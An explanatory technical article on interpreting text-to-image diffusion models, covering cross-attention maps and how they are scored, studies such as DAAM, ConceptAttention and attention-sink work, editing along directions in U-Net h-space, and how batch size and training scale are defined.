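# Interpreting the Internal Representations of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models, and How Training Scale Affects Them

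## What a text-to-image diffusion model represents, and what interpreting it means

Text-to-image diffusion models are neural networks that generate pictures from written descriptions. They start from random noise and remove it over a few dozen steps until a picture remains. Stable Diffusion, whose weights became public in 2022, is the best-known example; FLUX and Qwen-Image are more recent. At every step, the network computes a very large number of intermediate values, called activations, which depend on the prompt and the noise, while the network's weights stay fixed once training ends. Interpretability researchers study whether activations correspond to anything a person could name, such as a dog, a colour or the left half of the frame. They also study what makes this correspondence better or worse, and the scale of training is one possible factor.

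### From prompt to picture

The original Stable Diffusion consists of a text encoder, a denoising network and an image autoencoder. When it is given a prompt such as "a dog on a beach", a tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common word makes one token, while rarer words are split into several. *Trade-offs in Fine-tuned Diffusion Models Between Accuracy and Interpretability* (Dombrowski, Reynaud and colleagues, 2023), a study of chest X-ray models, reports that "cardiomegaly" becomes four. The text encoder then turns each token into a vector. This encoder is CLIP, a network trained to match captions with images. *RoentGen* (2022), which describes an earlier chest X-ray model built on Stable Diffusion, gives the format as at most 77 tokens with 768 numbers for each.

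On the image side, Stable Diffusion starts with a block of random numbers. This block is much smaller than the finished image because Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, meaning it does all its denoising on compressed images. A 512 × 512 pixel image with three colour values per pixel has 786,432 numbers. Its compressed version is a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers per cell, or 16,384 in total.

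The denoising network receives the noisy grid, a number for the noise level (the timestep) and the text vectors. The text enters through cross-attention. In each cross-attention layer every image location produces a query vector, every token produces a key vector and a value vector, and the layer computes

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values and $d$ is a normalising constant. For one image location, the softmax turns the match with each of the 77 tokens into weights that add up to one, and the location receives the average of the values under those weights. Collect the weight for "dog" at every location and you have a heat map in the shape of the image, the cross-attention map for that word.

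Each step runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty one, and then exaggerates the difference. This is classifier-free guidance. If $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's noise prediction, $z_t$ the noisy grid at noise level $t$, $c$ the prompt and $\varnothing$ the empty prompt, the prediction that the sampler uses is

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+w\,[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)]$$

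Dombrowski and colleagues set the guidance scale $w$ to 4 and used 75 denoising steps. Raising $w$ makes the image follow the prompt more closely and resemble typical training images less. If an edit to the activations changes the prompted prediction, guidance multiplies that change by $w$ in the combined prediction.

The sampler removes part of the predicted noise and passes the slightly cleaner grid back to the network. After the last step, the autoencoder's decoder expands the grid into pixels.

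### The training objective

Training starts from real pictures. The training program compresses a picture to $z_0$, draws random noise $\epsilon$, picks a noise level and mixes the two as $z_t=\alpha_t z_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$, where $\alpha_t$ shrinks and $\sigma_t$ grows as $t$ rises. The network has to recover the noise, and the loss is its average squared error:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z_0,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2\right]$$

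Nothing in this formula rewards activations that a person can understand. Whatever order they have is a by-product of predicting noise well.

Most newer models use flow matching instead, including those that Chickering, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained at Luma AI for *Abra*, a study of how diffusion models scale. Here the mixture is a straight line between the compressed image $x$ and the noise, $x_t=(1-t)x+t\epsilon$, and the network predicts the velocity along that line, $v=\epsilon-x$. Given $x_t$ and $t$, a correct velocity is enough to recover both the image and the noise, since $x=x_t-tv$ and $\epsilon=x_t+(1-t)v$. So flow matching differs from the earlier approach in the path from noise to image and in how heavily training weights errors at each noise level.

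In both versions, the network's task changes with the noise level. Chickering and colleagues analyze the two extremes for flow matching. At $t=1$ the grid is pure noise and holds no information about the image, so the network can do no better on the image part than predict an average. At $t=0$ the grid is a clean image and holds no information about the noise. Most of the error that training can remove is at intermediate noise levels. Even in the same layer, activations from a nearly clean image and from nearly pure noise therefore belong to quite different calculations.

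### U-Nets and transformers

Stable Diffusion 1, 2 and XL all denoise with a U-Net, which shrinks the grid in stages and then enlarges it. Skip connections carry activations directly from the first half to the second. The activations at the narrowest layer, taken at every denoising step, are called h-space. Text reaches the U-Net at many depths. In Stable Diffusion XL, according to *Quantitative Comparison of Fine-Tuning Techniques for Pretrained Latent Diffusion Models* (2025), two text encoders together supply 2,048 numbers per token, which cross-attention feeds into each layer.

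A diffusion transformer has no direct counterpart to h-space because it has no narrowest layer. It cuts the compressed image into patches, treats each patch as a token and sends the tokens through a stack of blocks of equal width. *DiT-Reward* (2026), which reuses Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large to score images, reports that the model has 38 layers, each 2,432 numbers wide.

The multimodal diffusion transformer of the Stable Diffusion 3 series also takes in text differently from the U-Net. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) describes how it keeps text and image in separate streams and joins them in a shared attention operation. Image tokens attend to words and to other image tokens in one softmax, so the weights on the words no longer add up to one at each location. The word vectors also change from layer to layer as they pick up information from the image. One can still extract a map for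 "dog" from the larger attention matrix, but it isn't equivalent to the U-Net's map. The practical reason for the switch is better prompt-following. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) reports that placing the text in the image's own sequence, with the same text encoder, raised the score on GenEval, which tests this ability, from 65.5 to 68.5.

Most leading open models now use transformers. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) from Alibaba's Qwen team describes a multimodal diffusion transformer with a frozen text encoder, whose weights stay fixed while the image network trains. Qwen-Image-2.1 followed as an open release in September, according to TechNode's *Alibaba's Qwen open-sources Qwen-Image-2.1 for unified image generation and editing* (2026). It has the same kinds of parts, as Unsloth's repackaged version, *Qwen-Image-2.1-GGUF*, needs an image autoencoder and the Qwen3-VL text encoder alongside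 the denoiser. Black Forest Labs calls its smaller model a "rectified flow transformer" in the model card *FLUX.2 klein base 4B*, and a community post, *FLUX 3 Model Overview*, lists the next generation as a diffusion transformer. The newest open FLUX model has 5.6 billion parameters, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) ranks it above Qwen-Image 2.1 (7 billion) and Krea 2 (12.9 billion) on internal tests.

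Findings about h-space concern an older design than the one most people now download. One recent open-weight model, Nvidia's Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B, does not use diffusion at all. It generates image tokens autoregressively, each conditioned on those before it, as the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reported in *英伟达开放Nemotron-Labs-Image-30B-A3B权重，完整框架部分评测超GPT Image 2* (2026).

### Four things called "latent space"

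The phrase "latent space" comes from older image generators, and it brought expectations with it. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, spells these out as four properties:

- **Density:** any point drawn from the space's distribution gives an image that resembles the training images.
- **Smoothness:** small moves around a point give similar images.
- **Organisation:** distances between points match the similarity that people perceive, and a point between two images gives a mixture of them.
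- **Relevance:** a change in the space makes a notable change to the output.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, meets all four. It turns one short vector into a whole picture in a single pass. Schaerf gives an example from a small autoencoder, in which one direction separates colour pictures from black-and-white ones. Moving a black-and-white picture's vector along that direction produces nearly the same picture in colour.

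At least four spaces in a diffusion model could be given the name. The first is the starting noise. This space is dense, because any draw of noise leads to a reasonable picture. It is smooth only over short distances, since a small change in the noise keeps the picture similar but a slightly larger one makes it jump to something else. Schaerf finds that the noise affects only composition and sees no organisation in the noise space.

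The text embedding is rather dense and smooth and strongly influences the picture, but it is organised linguistically at best. Schaerf generated an image from the point halfway between the embeddings of a dog and of an astronomer riding a horse, and got the interior of a room. This assessment concerns encoders such as CLIP and T5. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that diffusion transformers are generally moving to multimodal language models as text encoders, and the embeddings from these may not interpolate as badly.

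Latent diffusion takes its name from the space that holds the compressed image. Schaerf rates this space as neither dense nor smooth nor organised, and likens decoding it to unpacking a JPEG file. Schaerf also calls its relevance "purely arbitrary", which seems too strong, because the decoder receives only the compressed grid, and that grid determines every pixel. It might be fairer to call the space fully relevant but say that it explains very little, because it is the picture in another file format. The rating for organisation may also be becoming outdated. The Qwen team trained the Qwen-Image-2.0 autoencoder with an extra loss that aligns the compressed space with semantic representations, strongly at first and more loosely later, because such a space is easier for a denoiser to model.

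Most interpretability work studies the denoiser's layer activations, which form a separate space at each denoising step. Each layer's activations are a grid of vectors, perhaps 8 × 8 at the narrowest point of a U-Net, and the vector in the top left corner mostly concerns the top left of the picture. Schaerf swapped activations between pairs of pictures, layer by layer, and found no layer that was responsible for the whole image. All of these ratings are only a rough guide, because they rest on looking at example pictures, with no numerical threshold for "smooth" or "organised".

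A diffusion model has no equivalent of the GAN's vector $z$. A GAN computes the image as $G(z)$, so everything about the image depends on $z$. A diffusion model applies its network about fifty times, with the prompt as an input each time. If the sampler adds no new noise along the way, the starting noise and the prompt together determine the image exactly, but neither does so alone, and the pair offers no convenient directions to move in. H-space looks most like a bottleneck, but the skip connections carry information around it. Only the partly denoised grid passes from one step to the next, and the network recomputes its activations at each step, so an edit to h-space at one step affects later steps only by changing that grid.

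A researcher who wants to intervene must therefore choose a component, layer and timestep. Prakash, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), who present a software toolkit for such experiments in *DreamReader*, note that this gives researchers many more places to intervene in diffusion models than in language models. Their demonstration shows that the choice can matter. They trained a small edit on about 1,000 prompts with and without spectacles, then applied it in different parts of SDXL-Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion XL. The edit worked in the shrinking half of the U-Net for a picture of Simba, the cartoon lion, but worked best in the enlarging half for Jack Sparrow, the film pirate.

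### Three meanings of "interpretable"

"Interpretable" is as loose a word as "latent". Researchers apply it to three properties, and each has its own test.

Dombrowski and colleagues use cross-attention maps for localisation. If the prompt contains "dog", the map for that word should be high on the dog and low elsewhere. This can be scored on annotated images with AUC-ROC, the probability that a random pixel inside the annotated region has a higher weight than a random pixel outside it. Chance is 50%. A good score shows where the word's vector goes but not what effect it has there, because the map contains only the attention weights and not the values $V$ that they multiply.

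Other researchers look for directions. They replace an activation $h$ with $h+\lambda d$, for some fixed vector $d$ and strength $\lambda$, and check whether one property of the picture changes while the rest stays the same. This tests causes, so it is more demanding than looking at a map. It is easy to neglect checking that the rest stays the same. The edit to the upsampling half of the U-Net that gave Jack Sparrow his spectacles also lowered the CLIP score, which measures how well the picture matches the prompt, from 0.32 for an unedited picture to 0.25, so something besides the spectacles changed. The edit used LoReFT, which learns an adjustment within a small subspace and is more flexible than a single direction, but the same standard applies to it.

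The third test is the linear probe. A researcher freezes the model, records its activations for a set of labelled images and fits a linear classifier to them. Chickering and colleagues do this with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. High accuracy on new images shows that the activations contain information about the labels in a simple form, though the denoiser may not use it.

A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, as with CLIP's end-of-text token. CLIP's training makes the vector at that position summarize the whole caption so that it matches the right image, and a simple classifier should easily read "dog" from it. The vector would therefore count as interpretable under a probing test. Yet Schaerf reports that it is not relevant to the diffusion model's final image, so editing it would not change the dog. This result may not carry over from older models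 to Stable Diffusion 3.5, which also feeds in CLIP's pooled caption vectors as a global signal alongside the noise level.

A model can generate more realistic images and still have poor attention maps. Dombrowski and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on chest X-rays in two ways, and the version with a trained text encoder produced the more realistic images, but its attention maps for disease words highlighted the ribs and spine. They took this as a sign that the model lacked any semantic understanding of its prompts, which is a broad conclusion to draw from one kind of test. A probe might still find the disease in the same model's activations, or moving the activations in some direction might add the disease to an image of a healthy chest.

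### Batch size, images seen and compute

Claims about scale run several quantities together, and the largest model in the *Abra* study is a convenient one for taking them apart.

| Quantity | Definition | *Abra*, 2B model |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, $B$ | training images averaged for one weight update | 4,032 |
| Training steps, $S$ | number of weight updates | 191,000 |
| Images seen | $B\times S$, counting repeats | 770 million |
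| Model size, $N$ | parameters of the denoiser, without the text encoder | 1.97 billion |
| Image tokens, $D$ | images seen × 1,024 tokens per image | $7.9\times10^{11}$ |
| Tokens per parameter | $D/N$ | 400 |
| Training compute, $C$ | arithmetic operations (FLOPs), roughly $6ND$ | about $10^{22}$ |

The factor of 6 is a rule of thumb that combines about two operations per parameter and token to compute the prediction with about four more to work out how to correct it. Chickering and colleagues found that the true count is somewhat higher, by an amount that varies with model size. Their dataset held 100 million images, so training on 770 million took nearly eight passes through it.

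Batch size has a narrower effect than the other quantities. Each update follows the average gradient over the batch, and the variance of the random error in that average shrinks in proportion to $1/B$. Diffusion training has a lot of this error because each image in the batch gets its own random noise and noise level. In one of the smaller *Abra* models, the loss varied between batches by four to seven times as much as it improved over 10,000 steps. A larger batch gives steadier updates, but it may or may not change the activations at the end of training.

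Batch size seldom changes alone, which makes models harder to compare. If the batch is halved and the steps are doubled, the model trains on the same number of images for the same compute, but in twice as many noisier updates. If the number of steps stays the same, it trains on half as many images. The *Abra* models raise the batch from 128 to 4,032 as they grow from 60 million to 2 billion parameters, with the number of steps roughly constant, so the larger models differ from the smaller ones in size, data and batch all at once. Chickering and colleagues list the scaling of batch size among the questions they left unstudied. Current commercial training runs are larger still. The first stage for Qwen-Image-2.0 took 700,000 steps with batches of 32,000 and 16,000 images, so it processed somewhere between 11 and 22 billion images.

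Dombrowski and colleagues wrote that Stable Diffusion's original batch size of 2,048 allowed it to "learn a joint representation of the text and the image", and that this makes its latent space interpretable. Here, "latent space" means the activations behind the model's attention maps. If the claim is literally true, the same model trained on the same number of images with a smaller batch would have attention maps that match the words less well.

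## Attention maps: whether words point to the right parts of the image

To test that prediction, researchers need a method for computing one map per word and a method for scoring each map against the image. There are several options for both, and the choice can change a score about as much as switching models does.

### From one image location to a heat map

Suppose the prompt has only three words and the cross-attention scores $QK^T/\sqrt d$ at one image location are 2 for "dog", 1 for "beach" and 0 for "the". The softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides by the total:

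$$\frac{e^2}{e^2+e^1+e^0}=\frac{7.39}{11.11}\approx0.67,\qquad \frac{2.72}{11.11}\approx0.24,\qquad \frac{1}{11.11}\approx0.09$$

The location then receives 0.67 of the value vector for "dog", 0.24 of the one for "beach" and 0.09 of the one for "the". If the score for "the" rises from 0 to 2 while the others stay the same, the weight for "dog" drops to 0.42, although the location matches "dog" as well as before. A word's map therefore depends on the rest of the prompt.

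The network repeats this calculation many times. Stable Diffusion 1 has 128 cross-attention heads, which are parallel copies of the operation with their own learned weights, and each head produces a map at every denoising step. Over 50 steps that makes 6,400 maps for one word, at several resolutions. The usual solution is to enlarge them all to the same size and add them up:

$$\hat M_k[x,y]=\sum_{t}\sum_{h}\tilde A^{(h)}_{t,k}[x,y]$$

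Here $\tilde A^{(h)}_{t,k}$ is the enlarged map for word $k$ from head $h$ at step $t$. Dividing by the number of maps gives their average, which looks the same.

### Scoring a map

A toy image with six pixels can show how the common scores differ. Two pixels belong to the object and have attention values of 0.9 and 0.5. The four background pixels have values of 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

An object pixel and a background pixel can be paired in eight ways. The object pixel has the higher value in seven of them, so the AUC-ROC is 87.5%. Top-1 accuracy usually means the share of images in which the map's highest point lies on the object, as it does here.

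Computing intersection over union (IoU) requires turning the attention map into a yes-or-no mask by choosing a cut-off. A cut-off at 40% of the map's maximum gives a four-pixel mask. The mask and the object share two pixels and together cover four, so the IoU is 2/4, or 0.5. Papers often report a mean IoU, but some average only over images while others also average the object's score with the background's, so scores are rarely comparable between papers.

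The contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) compares the mean value inside the object with the mean outside, relative to the spread in both regions:

$$\text{CNR}=\frac{\mu_{in}-\mu_{out}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{in}^2+\sigma_{out}^2}}=\frac{0.7-0.3}{\sqrt{0.04+0.05}}\approx1.33$$

Some versions take the absolute value of the difference. Replacing each value $v$ in the map with $1-v$, so that the map is now brightest on the background, shows the effect.

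| Score | Original map | Inverted map |
|---|---|---|
| AUC-ROC | 87.5% | 12.5% |
| Highest point on the object | yes | no |
| IoU, cut-off at 40% of maximum | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| CNR with absolute value | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| CNR without absolute value | 1.33 | −1.33 |

When scores are absolute values, a map that systematically avoids the object scores as well as one that finds it. Keeping the sign distinguishes the two, and it also changes averages over many images because negative scores can cancel positive ones.

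### The first maps and the first edits

In *What the DAAM*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2022) made the summed map a standard tool, under the name "diffusion attentive attribution maps" (DAAM). They generated 100 images with Stable Diffusion 2 from ordinary captions and another 100 from captions with randomly swapped nouns, then traced the objects by hand. On the ordinary captions, the maps reached a mean IoU of 64.8 (out of 100) for 80 common kinds of object. A mask covering the whole image would score 20.4, while the best network trained on labelled outlines scored 84.0. Swapping the nouns lowered the DAAM score only to 60.8, so the maps do not depend much on familiar combinations of objects. Human raters judged the maps for verbs and adjectives to be about "good", and those for numerals and adverbs closer to "fair".

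The maps are less specific to single words than these scores suggest. For pairs of unrelated words in the same prompt, Tang and colleagues measured an average IoU of 47.5 between the two maps. They also tested prompts of the form "a giraffe and a zebra". Both objects appeared in 52% of images when the nouns were of the same kind and in 61% when they were not. When the two nouns' maps overlapped little, more than 70% of the images were correct, and when they overlapped heavily, at most 36% were. The overlap could cause the failure or result from it, since if the model draws only one animal, both words' maps can only highlight that animal.

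Changing the maps is a better way to find out what they do. Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) had already done this with Google's Imagen model in *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*. They generated a picture of a "lemon cake", then ran the model on "pumpkin cake" from the same starting noise, but replaced the second run's attention maps with those from the first. The value vectors still came from the new prompt. This produced a pumpkin cake in the lemon cake's layout. When the maps were not replaced, changing one word produced a completely different composition.

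They could also strengthen or weaken a word's effect by multiplying its map by a number between −2 and 2, for example to put more or less snow on a mountain. When they changed "bicycle" to "car" but kept the old maps through every denoising step, the picture still showed a bicycle. When they stopped using the old maps partway through, the car could take its own shape. These edits are good evidence that the maps influence layout, particularly in the early steps, though the evidence consists of example pictures rather than scores.

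### Finding birds without labels

Before their chest X-ray study, Dombrowski, Reynaud and colleagues tried using attention maps to outline objects in ordinary photographs without any hand-drawn labels (*Foreground-Background Separation through Concept Distillation from Generative Image Foundation Models*, 2022). They compressed a real photograph and added noise. A pretrained latent diffusion model then took one denoising step with the prompt "a photo of a bird", and they recorded the map for "bird" in every cross-attention layer. They repeated this at different noise levels and added up all the maps. Using several random draws of noise per level improved the result only slightly, so they used one.

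On 11,788 bird photographs, the summed maps reached an AUC-ROC of 97.1%. The score rose as the sum included noisier steps, up to about 40 of the 50, and then fell. At the ten noisiest steps, the input is close to pure noise and the bird is hardly visible.

The same maps made poor outlines. Dombrowski and colleagues assumed that each map's values form two clusters, one for the bird and one for everything else, and split the pixels accordingly. The resulting masks had an IoU of only 29.0, even though they classified 83.5% of pixels correctly. The maps have a resolution of just 64 × 64, and the masks spread well beyond the bird's edges. This spread hardly lowers AUC-ROC, which depends only on how the pixels are ranked, because most background pixels are far from the bird and easy to rank below it. An AUC-ROC of 97.1% therefore shows that the maps roughly locate the bird, but gives little evidence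 of whether they follow its shape.

The rest of the pipeline repairs the outlines. It fine-tunes the diffusion model to paint plausible background over the masked area, then subtracts the repainted picture from the original to find what disappeared. This raised the IoU to 63.6. A separate segmentation network trained on the improved masks reached 75.1, and 77.2 with extra synthetic images, compared with 88.3 for a network trained on human labels. Most of the gain from 29.0 to 77.2 comes from the repainting and the extra network, so 77.2 does not measure how well attention locates birds. The maps also had systematic errors, such as including the branch a bird was clinging to. On chest X-rays, the maps' AUC-ROC was 79.6% after fine-tuning.

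### Choosing which maps to add

Adding up every head treats them all as equally informative. In *Selective Aggregation of Attention Maps Improves Diffusion-Based Visual Interpretation*, Park, Ko and colleagues (2026) instead ranked the 128 heads of Stable Diffusion 1.4 by how strongly they respond to words for animals. They averaged the top 30 and got a mean IoU of 0.777, compared with 0.754 for DAAM. The 30 lowest-ranked heads scored 0.617.

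The large gap between the top and bottom heads is more convincing than the small gain over DAAM. The test used 100 images of animals, with outlines drawn by another neural network, and the researchers chose to use 30 heads based on those same images. With 20 or 40 heads at the same cut-off, the score falls below DAAM's. Their most interesting example doesn't depend on the exact number of heads. Given a prompt about a mouse and other office objects on a desk, the model drew both an animal and a computer mouse. The "animal" heads highlighted only the animal and the "electronics" heads only the computer mouse, whereas the DAAM map for "mouse" covered both.

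### Maps in diffusion transformers

The shared attention operation in transformers makes word maps harder to extract. *ConceptAttention* (Helbling, Meral and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to extract them from a fast version of FLUX.1. The user lists concepts, such as "dog", "grass" and "sky", which need not appear in the prompt. Each concept becomes an extra vector that passes through the layers with the same weights as the prompt's words. These vectors attend to the image patches and to each other, but the patches do not attend to them, so adding them does not change the picture.

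The maps do not come from queries and keys. Every attention operation outputs a new vector for each patch, $o_x$, and for each concept, $o_c$, and the map is based on how well these match:

$$\text{map}=\text{softmax}(o_x\,o_c^{T})$$

Each patch's values for the listed concepts therefore add up to one. Helbling and colleagues averaged the maps from the last 10 of 18 layers. They tested the averaged maps on 4,276 real photographs with one main object each, and on 1,449 photographs from a second collection, where a single photograph can contain several kinds of object.

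| Model | Method | Mean IoU, one main object | Mean IoU, several classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 (U-Net) | DAAM | 47.6 | not reported |
| Stable Diffusion XL (U-Net) | DAAM | 64.6 | 11.0 |
| FLUX.1 (transformer) | query–key attention | 59.9 | 27.0 |
| FLUX.1 (transformer) | ConceptAttention | 71.0 | 51.4 |

Comparing the value vectors alone gave only 29.7 on the first test, so the location information becomes readable after attention has mixed the vectors. Letting the concepts attend to each other added about nine points. The best noise level was in the middle of the range, even though a cleaner image contains more information about the object. *MMDiff* (2026), which extracts segmentations with the same kind of concept vectors, reports that averaging over all the prompt's tokens blurs a map because the tokens include articles and punctuation.

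Localisation scores depend on how they are measured as well as on the model, which matters for any claim about training scale. With DAAM, moving from Stable Diffusion 2 to XL raised the score by 17 points. Within FLUX.1, reading the same network in a different way raised it by 11. DAAM's score for Stable Diffusion 2, measured on real photographs with a different cut-off, is also 17 points below the score Tang and colleagues reported for generated images. Localisation scores from two training runs with different batch sizes can therefore show the effect of batch size only if the images, prompts, layers, noise levels and cut-off are all the same.

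Transformers also attend heavily to positions with no obvious connection to the prompt. In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) found such "sinks" in FLUX.1 and Z-Image, another open diffusion transformer. The sinks were at the boundary between text and image tokens, at fixed places in the text and in corners of the image. In FLUX.1, the bottom left corner was among the five most-attended positions in 18% of heads. A word map that includes those heads may highlight that corner regardless of what the picture shows. Only 3 to 5% of heads concentrate their attention on sinks, but switching off the strongest of them changed the output more than switching off other heads did. Suppressing the sink positions often had little effect.

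### Whether the map explains the picture

A map can be accurate for reasons unrelated to the word's meaning. The weights at each location must add up to one, so where "bird" receives little, other tokens must receive most of the weight. Dombrowski and colleagues scored the map of every token in "a photo of a bird" and found that the marker at the start of the text had very low weights on the bird and high weights elsewhere. Inverting its map would locate the bird, even though the marker doesn't mean "not a bird". A CNR that uses the absolute value would therefore give a good score to a meaningless token.

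The tokens after "bird" only pad the text to 77 positions, yet their maps located the bird nearly as well as the map for "bird" did. Text encoders mix information between positions before the image network receives it, so the vector at a word's position doesn't represent only that word. In Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder, each position takes in information from all the positions before it. This might explain a result from Tang and colleagues, who fixed all the attention maps for "a rusty shovel sitting in a clean shed" and then replaced "rusty" with "wooden". The shed turned wooden too, even though every map stayed the same. The broad map for "rusty" could account for this, but so could the vector for "shed", which comes later in the prompt and may carry the adjective.

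This weakens conclusions drawn from bad maps as much as those drawn from good ones. If a disease word has a poor map, the word's meaning may still influence the image through a neighbouring token.

A token can receive a lot of attention without being needed for the image to match its prompt. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Transformers*, Wu and Summa (2026) identified the most-attended token for each head at each step of Stable Diffusion 3 and set its weight to zero. In the middle layer they studied most closely, this token had been getting about 9.5% of all attention. Over 553 prompts, the CLIP score, which measures how well image and prompt match, changed by 0.0005, within the 0.002 that they treated as no difference. The pictures changed about six times as much as when they masked random tokens, so heavy attention was a sign of influence on the picture's appearance. CLIP scores are a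 coarse measure, though, and Wu and Summa did not determine whether the masked tokens were content words or padding.

The most direct evidence comes from Qwen-Image, which encodes its prompts with a chat model. The encoder wraps each prompt in fixed formatting tokens, and the image network receives five of them along with the prompt. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that on short prompts these five tokens get 76% of the attention that image patches give to text. On prompts with about 82 content tokens, their share is 29%, though each formatting token still gets seven times as much attention as the average content token.

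They then ran the model on "An apple" and "A banana" and copied queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run, one group of heads at a time. When they started with the heads that put the most weight on the prompt's words, the picture drifted towards a portrait of a person instead of becoming a banana. The model produces the same kind of portrait when the prompt is empty. Starting with the heads that put the least weight on those words turned the apple into a banana after they had copied only about 18% of the 1,440 heads.

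Blocking the formatting tokens from attending to the prompt left the apple intact, but blocking them from attending to the image erased the apple within two layers. Li and colleagues conclude that the prompt's content enters the image patches in the first layer, the formatting tokens collect it from there, and deeper layers get it from the formatting tokens.

The swaps used a sped-up model and a single denoising step. A second experiment used complete generations, with 288 heads switched off during the last 80% of the steps. Switching off the heads with the most attention on the prompt's words lowered the GenEval score for prompt-following only from 76.1 to 75.5, while switching off 288 random heads lowered it to 51.3. The heads that attend most to the words may still matter in the first steps, which the experiment did not test. But a "dog" map taken from them in later steps could fit the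 dog closely even though the picture barely depends on those heads.

ConceptAttention has this limitation by design because its concept vectors cannot affect the image. In that respect, its maps are closer to a probe.

One alternative is to measure a word's effect on the network's predictions and ignore attention altogether. Zawar, Dewan and colleagues (2024), in *DiffusionPID*, who describe DAAM maps as generally very noisy, build on an estimate of the information that a text $y$ provides about an image $x$:

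$$i(y;x)=\tfrac12\int \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon}\left[\lVert\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha)-\hat\epsilon_\alpha(x_\alpha\mid y)\rVert^2\right]d\alpha$$

$\alpha$ is the noise level, where higher values mean a cleaner image, and $x_\alpha$ is the image with that much noise. The formula sums the squared differences between the noise predictions with and without the text, and computing this separately at each location gives a map. To isolate a single word, one compares the full prompt with the prompt without that word. Zawar and colleagues also separate what two words contribute jointly from what each adds alone, as with "baseball" and "bat", where "baseball" rules out the animal. The formula is exact only for a perfect denoiser, which a real one approximates. But it uses only the network's outputs, so it works on both U-Nets and transformers.

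## Changing an image by moving along a direction in its activations

An attention map can fit an object closely even when the picture barely depends on that map. Adding a direction to the activations is a more direct test because it shows how the activations affect the picture. GANs have many directions that each change one property, such as whether a face smiles. Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022), in *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, found such directions in diffusion models. They found them in h-space, the activations at the U-Net's narrowest layer, or bottleneck. Their models were simpler than Stable Diffusion. They worked directly on pixels without a prompt, and most generated a single kind of picture, such as faces, dogs, churches or bedrooms.

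### Shifting the bottleneck

For a 256 × 256 pixel picture, the narrowest layer of the face model is an 8 × 8 grid with 512 numbers per cell, or 32,768 in total, compared with 196,608 in the picture. Kwon and colleagues chose this layer because it has the smallest grid, receives no direct skip connection, and comes just before the network starts to enlarge the grid.

An edit to this layer reaches the picture through the network's noise prediction, which the sampler uses twice at each step. Since $x_t=\alpha_t x_0+\sigma_t\epsilon$, the noise prediction $\hat\epsilon$ implies a prediction of the clean picture:

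$$P_t=\frac{x_t-\sigma_t\hat\epsilon}{\alpha_t}$$

DDIM, a sampler that adds no new noise, then mixes this clean picture with slightly less of the predicted noise than before:

$$x_{t-1}=\alpha_{t-1}P_t+\sigma_{t-1}\hat\epsilon$$

If an edit shifts $\hat\epsilon$ by $\Delta\epsilon$, the two terms change in opposite directions. Suppose $\alpha_t=0.700$ and $\alpha_{t-1}=0.702$, which are plausible values for neighbouring steps out of 1,000. The first term changes by $-0.716\,\Delta\epsilon$ and the second by $+0.712\,\Delta\epsilon$, for a net change of only $-0.004\,\Delta\epsilon$. Kwon and colleagues added random noise to both terms and got a picture that looked identical to the original.

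Their solution is to apply the shift only to the predicted clean picture and leave the remaining noise alone:

$$x_{t-1}=\alpha_{t-1}P_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid h_t+\Delta h_t)\big)+\sigma_{t-1}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid h_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the bottleneck activation and $\Delta h_t$ is the edit. This method is called the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. It runs the network twice per step, once with the edit and once without.

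The asymmetry turned out to be useful but not essential. Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, shifted both terms and got very similar edits once they had adjusted the strength. The arithmetic suggests why. What is left over at each step is tiny, but it accumulates if the shift keeps pointing the same way. Ignoring how the network reacts to its changed input, a constant shift between steps $a$ and $b$ changes $x_b/\alpha_b$ by

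$$\left(\frac{\sigma_b}{\alpha_b}-\frac{\sigma_a}{\alpha_a}\right)\Delta\epsilon$$

If $\sigma/\alpha$ falls from 10 to 1 over the edited steps, the total is $-9\,\Delta\epsilon$, which is far from negligible.

To find the shift for a smile, Kwon and colleagues subtracted CLIP's vector for "face" from its vector for "smiling face". They then trained $\Delta h_t$ so that the edit moved CLIP's vector for the picture in the same direction, with a penalty for changing the picture more than necessary. A small network computes $\Delta h_t$ from $h_t$ and the timestep, while the diffusion model stays frozen. Training on 1,000 pictures took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards. The edit applies only to the earlier steps, from 1,000 down to 513 for a smile. Larger changes need more steps, so the edit that turns a photograph into a Frida Kahlo self-portrait continues to step 321.

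### How regular h-space is

Kwon and colleagues claimed that this space has several properties, including homogeneity, which means that the same shift has the same effect on every picture. They optimised a shift to make one face smile and added it to other faces, which then smiled too. When they did the same with a shift to the predicted noise, the other faces came out distorted. Their usual method is a weaker test of homogeneity, because the small network can adapt its shift to each picture. They therefore also replaced its output with the average over 20 pictures, and the edits looked almost the same.

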